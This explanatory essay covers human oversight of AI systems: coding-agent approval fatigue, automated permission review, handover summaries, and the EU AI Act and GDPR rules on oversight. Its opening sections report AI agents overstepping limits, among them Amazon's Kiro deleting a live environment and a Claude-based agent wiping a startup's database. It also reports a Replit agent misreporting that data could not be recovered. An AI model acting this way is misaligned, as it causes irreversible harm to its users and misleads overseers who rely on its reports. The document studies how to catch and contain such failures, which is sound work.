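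### Amazon's disputed outages

In December 2025 an Amazon cloud service went down for 13 hours after the company's coding agent, Kiro, chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. Unnamed employees gave this account to the Financial Times, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*. Kiro normally needed two people to sign off its changes, but in this case it had its operator's permissions, which were wider than intended.

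Amazon blamed user error instead of AI. It said that a wrongly configured role had caused the problem, that the same could happen with any tool or manual action, and that the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions. The employees' account is compatible with this, because it explains why the deletion happened, while the role explains why it was possible. Amazon didn't say in its statement whether Kiro chose to delete anything. It later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, so it evidently thought that the existing approvals were insufficient.

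The second dispute concerns Amazon's shopping site, which had four serious incidents in one week around the start of March 2026, including a nearly six-hour outage. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays reports that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, senior vice president Dave Treadwell wrote in a briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes.

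Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It also says that only one of the incidents involved such a tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon describes the cause as unrelated to AI, which is hard to accept when the advice came from an AI tool, though Amazon's systems should also have contained the mistake. The public evidence doesn't show whether the sign-off rule took effect. It may have been a proposal that Amazon dropped, or the company and the newspaper may mean different things by "requirement".

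Such a rule might have helped if the senior engineer knew that the wiki was out of date, but it would also take a lot of her time. If eight colleagues each sent her ten changes a day and she spent five minutes on each change, she would need six hours and 40 minutes a day. If she had only one hour, she would have 45 seconds for each change and would soon provide little oversight.

### Asking less often

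The simplest remedy for approval fatigue is to make fewer, more meaningful requests. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People apparently exercise judgement when they have something substantial to judge. But users may reject a plan simply because it isn't what they wanted, so the 39% doesn't show that they catch dangerous plans. The agent may also depart from a plan after it is approved.

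Users can instead review a finished batch of work. This suits edits to a project's files, because programmers keep earlier versions and can restore them, but it doesn't help when the agent has already sent an email.

A short list of actions that always need a person would reserve attention for the worst cases. For example, Anthropic's automated reviewer never approves sending a user's code or passwords to an outside service, so users must do that themselves. Such a list is somewhat inconvenient and may be incomplete. Asking for approval is also not enough by itself, since most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command that looked like all the other requests. Mitchell and colleagues suggest making users choose between alternatives, or state what an approval assumes, when the stakes are high. This is worth testing, but they warn that people may dislike systems that make them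 think harder.

### Limiting the damage

Restricting an agent's access works even when nobody is paying attention. In April 2026 an agent running on a Claude model deleted the live database of the startup PocketOS. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the founder mainly blamed the surrounding systems. The hosting company, Railway, had not required confirmation for the deletion, and the backups were stored with the live data.

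Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab explains that customers who deleted data through its website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, while deletions through its programming interface took effect immediately. Railway recovered the data and now applies the 48-hour delay to both. The evidence comes from individual cases, but the reasoning is strong, because a delay gives the same protection whether an agent, a script or a tired employee made the mistake.

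Anthropic describes running an agent in a closed environment as safe but a lot of work to maintain, because users have to configure each new capability, and as unsuitable for tasks that need network access. A delay before deletion also doesn't help with leaks, because nobody can recall a password once it is public.

### Letting software review the requests

Automated review has the most data behind it. In Anthropic's earlier tests, its reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The reviewer also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

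If ten in every 10,000 actions were dangerous, those rates would produce about eight correct blocks and 40 false ones. A person who got mostly false alerts might soon ignore them. Here the false alarms go to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task, so they use some computing time instead of someone's attention.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% with automated review. This is weaker evidence than the results from the planted commands, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

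In most of the automated reviewer's misses that Anthropic examined, the software had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Users know what they meant, so they could in principle catch these errors. In the planted-command test, though, the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer allowed. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That is sensible if they examine a few such changes carefully, but the test suggests that clicking through ordinary requests would add very little protection.

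### When the person has to take over

Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. By then she may not have looked at the work for hours, so she needs to know what the agent has changed, what it was trying to do and what remains unfinished.

A summary written by the agent alone may repeat the agent's mistakes, as the Replit agent's did about recovering the data. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human–AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) tested a more careful method on 13 partly finished tasks from a laboratory exercise. The software compared the system's log with a report by the person who had been doing the task, marked where each fact came from and flagged contradictions. The combined summaries preserved more useful information than either source alone and contained much less misinformation than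 summaries a language model wrote directly from the same material.

For a coding agent, the equivalent would be a system that checks the agent's account against the record of commands it ran and the state of the files and backups. Lemkin might then have seen the claim that recovery was impossible next to a list of restorable versions. Developers would have to build such a system for each kind of task, and its output would take time to read. Bishop and colleagues scored the summaries without watching anyone resume a task from them, and their exercise did not involve coding, so it is unclear how much a programmer would gain.

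## The human oversight rules of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires human oversight only for systems it classifies as *high-risk*. Some of these have a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as deciding who gets public benefits, credit or a job. Others are products that are covered by the laws listed in Annex I and already need an outside safety check, such as many medical devices, or safety components of those products. A programmer who approves her coding agent's requests without checking them therefore generally breaks no European rule on human oversight.

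A European version of the fruit picker's benefits model, or of a sepsis model, would probably be high-risk. Most drug-safety alerts would not be, because they mostly follow fixed rules, and the Act's definition of an AI system, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* quotes, covers software that infers how to produce its outputs. Self-driving cars come under separate vehicle laws, which the EU plans to align with the Act later.

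### Duties of providers and deployers

The European Commission publishes the Act online article by article. Article 14 mainly binds the *provider*, which develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

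- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

For systems that recognise people at a distance, such as live facial recognition, at least two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing and border control, where a false match can lead to someone being detained.

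The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or a benefits agency. Article 26 of the Act requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

*Article 12* of the Act requires high-risk systems to automatically record events that help people spot risks and monitor how the systems work. Deployers must keep these logs for at least six months. *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses the output of most Annex III systems to make a decision that significantly affects them. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

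### When the duties apply

The duties on high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The law firm William Fry says the duties themselves have hardly changed.

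Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a bank began using a credit-scoring model in 2026 and never significantly changed its design, the oversight duties might never apply to that model. This may depend on whether yearly retraining counts as a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so a benefits agency's unchanged model could stay exempt for two years and eight months after the main deadline.

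The same regulation weakened a duty, in force since February 2025, to make sure that staff understand AI. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support this understanding, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The separate requirement for competent overseers of high-risk systems remains, but does not yet apply.

The EU did not postpone the part of the Act that contains the right to an explanation. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the right's starting date as 2 August 2026, so it appears to apply already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Older systems may also be exempt. People who ask for an explanation today may therefore have to argue that they already have the right to one.

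### Four failures the Act might prevent

| Failure | Closest provision | What the Act does |
|---|---|---|
| Overloaded reviewer | Effective oversight, "necessary support" | Silent on workload, though the general duties may cover it |
| Override without a recorded reason | Automatic logs | Permits recording the reason but does not require it |
| Case with no exception path | Power to disregard, override or reverse an output | Requires a path for the overseer, but none for the person affected |
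| Handoff without enough time | Monitoring, stop function | Silent on time, though the general duties may cover it |

A regulator could reasonably argue that a doctor who signs a denial every 1.2 seconds, as Cigna's reportedly did, isn't exercising effective oversight, and that "necessary support" includes time to read the file. But Article 26 also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, and a company would cite that in its defence. A provider could settle the matter by setting a maximum caseload in its instructions, which deployers have to follow, but it has little commercial reason to do so because the limit would make its product more expensive to use.

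The logging rules mostly cover the system and include little about the people around it. Only systems that recognise people at a distance must log who checked a result. The draft logging standard from the European standards bodies, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), also has a clause on the people involved in review only for those systems. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and errors don't satisfy Article 12 when people and software decide together. It proposes also recording when authority passes from one to the other, when someone exercised oversight and who owned the final decision. Such a log would be much more useful, but Article 12 doesn't clearly require it, and the proposal lists no field for the overseer's reason.

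The six-month minimum can also be too short. Allegheny County's tool predicts whether a court will remove a child within two years, so an agency that kept its logs for only six months would delete them 18 months before it knew the outcome. Article 26 also requires the period to be "appropriate to the intended purpose", which in this case should mean well over two years.

The Act is clearest about exception paths. If a European agency locked the results of a high-risk system, as Australia's health department did with its aged-care algorithm, it would probably violate the requirement that overseers be able to override an output. But Article 14 doesn't require the agency to let the person affected reach the overseer. The fruit picker might learn from an explanation that software had flagged her double wage, but the call centre still couldn't reopen her file. Article 27, as passed in 2024, requires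 public bodies to describe their complaint arrangements before they first use such a system, but it doesn't set a standard for those arrangements.

During a handoff, a stop button helps only if the operator learns in time that she should press it. Uber's operator could have braked at any moment, but the alert came too late to help her. A "safe state" also depends on the surroundings, since a stopped robotaxi may be safe for its passenger but block an ambulance. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller et al., 2025) classifies short reaction times and late notification as workflow failures, and automation bias and fatigue as human failures. Of these four, Article 14 mentions only automation bias.

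Even the requirement on awareness of automation bias will be hard to enforce. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) criticises the Act for making providers responsible for this awareness, when the bias also depends on the setting in which people use the system. An inspector can check that a manual warns about the bias, but not whether a nurse remembers the warning during a night shift. Awareness may not be enough either, since planted errors misled even physicians with AI training.

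### Nominal human decisions under data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, instead gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene and contest the result.

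The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to have someone sign off on whatever the software produces. Europe's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in 2018 with guidelines under which human review counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA maintained that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The Court of Justice also worried about a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain a score it hadn't calculated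 and SCHUFA could say that it hadn't decided anything.

After this ruling, human sign-off is a weak defence if the person signing always follows the score. Approval by Australia's aged-care delegates, who cannot change the results they must approve, would probably not take a decision outside Article 22. Other cases are harder to judge, because frequent agreement alone doesn't show that a reviewer is inattentive, and the Court didn't say how much influence a score can have before Article 22 applies. Where it does apply, the remedy is often human intervention, so someone still has to make sure that the second person is better placed to review the case than the first.

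The AI Act gives organisations less reason to add a nominal reviewer. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat a system as high-risk whether or not a person is involved. The right to an explanation in Article 86 also covers decisions that people make based on a system's output. An AlgoSoc opinion piece questions how much this right adds if the GDPR already contains one, but concludes that it can still be useful. Article 86's coverage of decisions involving a person looks like a real addition.

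### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green reviewed 41 oversight policies and makes a more basic criticism. The policies rely on people to spot an algorithm's errors and give its advice the right weight, but Green argues that the evidence shows people mostly can't do this. The promise of oversight therefore legitimises flawed algorithms by making them look safer than they are.

Organisations use human overseers as a defence, as Allegheny County and UnitedHealth did when critics questioned their software. But either might have kept its software without human overseers, so the claim about legitimacy is plausible but difficult to test.

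Green wants to require agencies, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan through a democratic process.

The AI Act requires providers to show that a high-risk system complies before they sell it, but most providers of Annex III systems assess themselves, and outside assessment of these systems currently concerns only biometric ones. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to show that overseers catch errors in practice. Green's proposal would require that evidence, but a small council might have too few cases to detect a modest benefit, and it would go without any good the tool could do while collecting it. The field experiment in child protection, in which a risk score reduced racial disparities, suggests that this loss can be real.

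### Dignity, and better overseers

Some defenders of human review value it even when it doesn't make decisions more accurate. A woman who loses her home help can tell a person what the form left out and demand reasons from someone responsible for the decision. On this view, if she deals only with a score, the agency has failed to treat her with respect, even if the score is right. To contest a decision, people also need to know how it was made, and BEUC (2026), a European consumer organisation, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

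This is a good argument for giving people a hearing when they want one, but it does little to justify having a reviewer sign every output. A reviewer who spends a few seconds on a claimant's file and never hears from her does nothing for her dignity. The argument also doesn't settle how much accuracy to give up. Most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic study did worse than the algorithm, and people they wrongly detained might reasonably have preferred the algorithm.

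Another reply is that organisations can choose, train and test their overseers properly. The evidence for testing is better than the evidence for training. Performance varied a lot among radiologists and among judges, and planted errors can reveal who is paying attention. But testing doesn't give reviewers more time or information, so if an agency replaced its overloaded reviewers with better ones, the new reviewers might soon be overloaded too.

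The overseer's role also matters. In an example from Chiodo and colleagues, a route planner can offer a driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work out the trip with her step by step. They argue on theoretical grounds that closer involvement has the most potential for safety and makes the result easier to explain, but makes it harder to say who is responsible. Article 14 allows all three arrangements. Green's criticism applies most strongly to the first, in which the driver has the least to do and the most reason to stop paying attention.

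### Measuring whether oversight works

Traditional compliance tests cannot easily check whether oversight is effective, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). An inspector can see that an override button exists, but has to watch people use it on cases with known answers to learn whether it helps.

Suppose that a benefits model flags 1,000 claims, 700 of them correctly, and an agency tries out two groups of reviewers.

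| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags removed, out of 300 | 150 | 150 |
| Correct flags removed, out of 700 | 70 | 200 |
| Errors left, compared with 300 without reviewers | 220 | 350 |

Both groups spare 150 honest claimants, but Group B lets through 200 bad claims, so it makes more mistakes than the model would have made alone. Group B still does more good than harm if wrongly stopping a payment is more than a third worse than wrongly making one (200 / 150 = 1.33). Somebody has to make that judgement before the test, or the agency can pick whichever measure suits it afterwards.

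*Keeping an Eye on AI* similarly defines the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. It distinguishes three layers of oversight. A radiologist might correct one report in real time, a developer might look for a decline across thousands of reports, and a compliance officer might enforce the rules. This division makes sense given the heart-sound experiment, in which doctors working case by case mostly failed to report that the AI had deteriorated.

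The framework includes a template where organisations record who monitors what, what they can do about a problem and how often they check. Its developers tried the template in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. The Act's two-person rule for face matches may have the same weakness. The trials showed that filling in the template can reveal gaps in a plan, but they did not measure whether it prevented harm.

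*trustSense* (Kioskli, Fotis and colleagues) presents a questionnaire that assesses how mature an organisation's oversight practices are. It may help managers find missing procedures, but an organisation could score well and still have reviewers who miss most errors.

Technical standards could fill some of the gaps in the Act, because a provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. Germany's standards body, DIN, published the draft on human oversight in August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and it was open for comment until 7 October. DIN lists clauses on reaction time, overload, testing for automation bias, and cases where nobody could intervene in real time. These are the right subjects, and Article 14 omits two of them. How much the standard helps will depend on whether it requires providers to meet limits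 or only to document their choices, and on whether deployers provide the staff.

The Commission also has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26. A draft international guide, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was open for comment until February 2026. Organisations can use interim advice such as the guide from Spain's AI agency, AESIA. That guide is not legally binding, and AESIA expects to revise it as the European standards develop.
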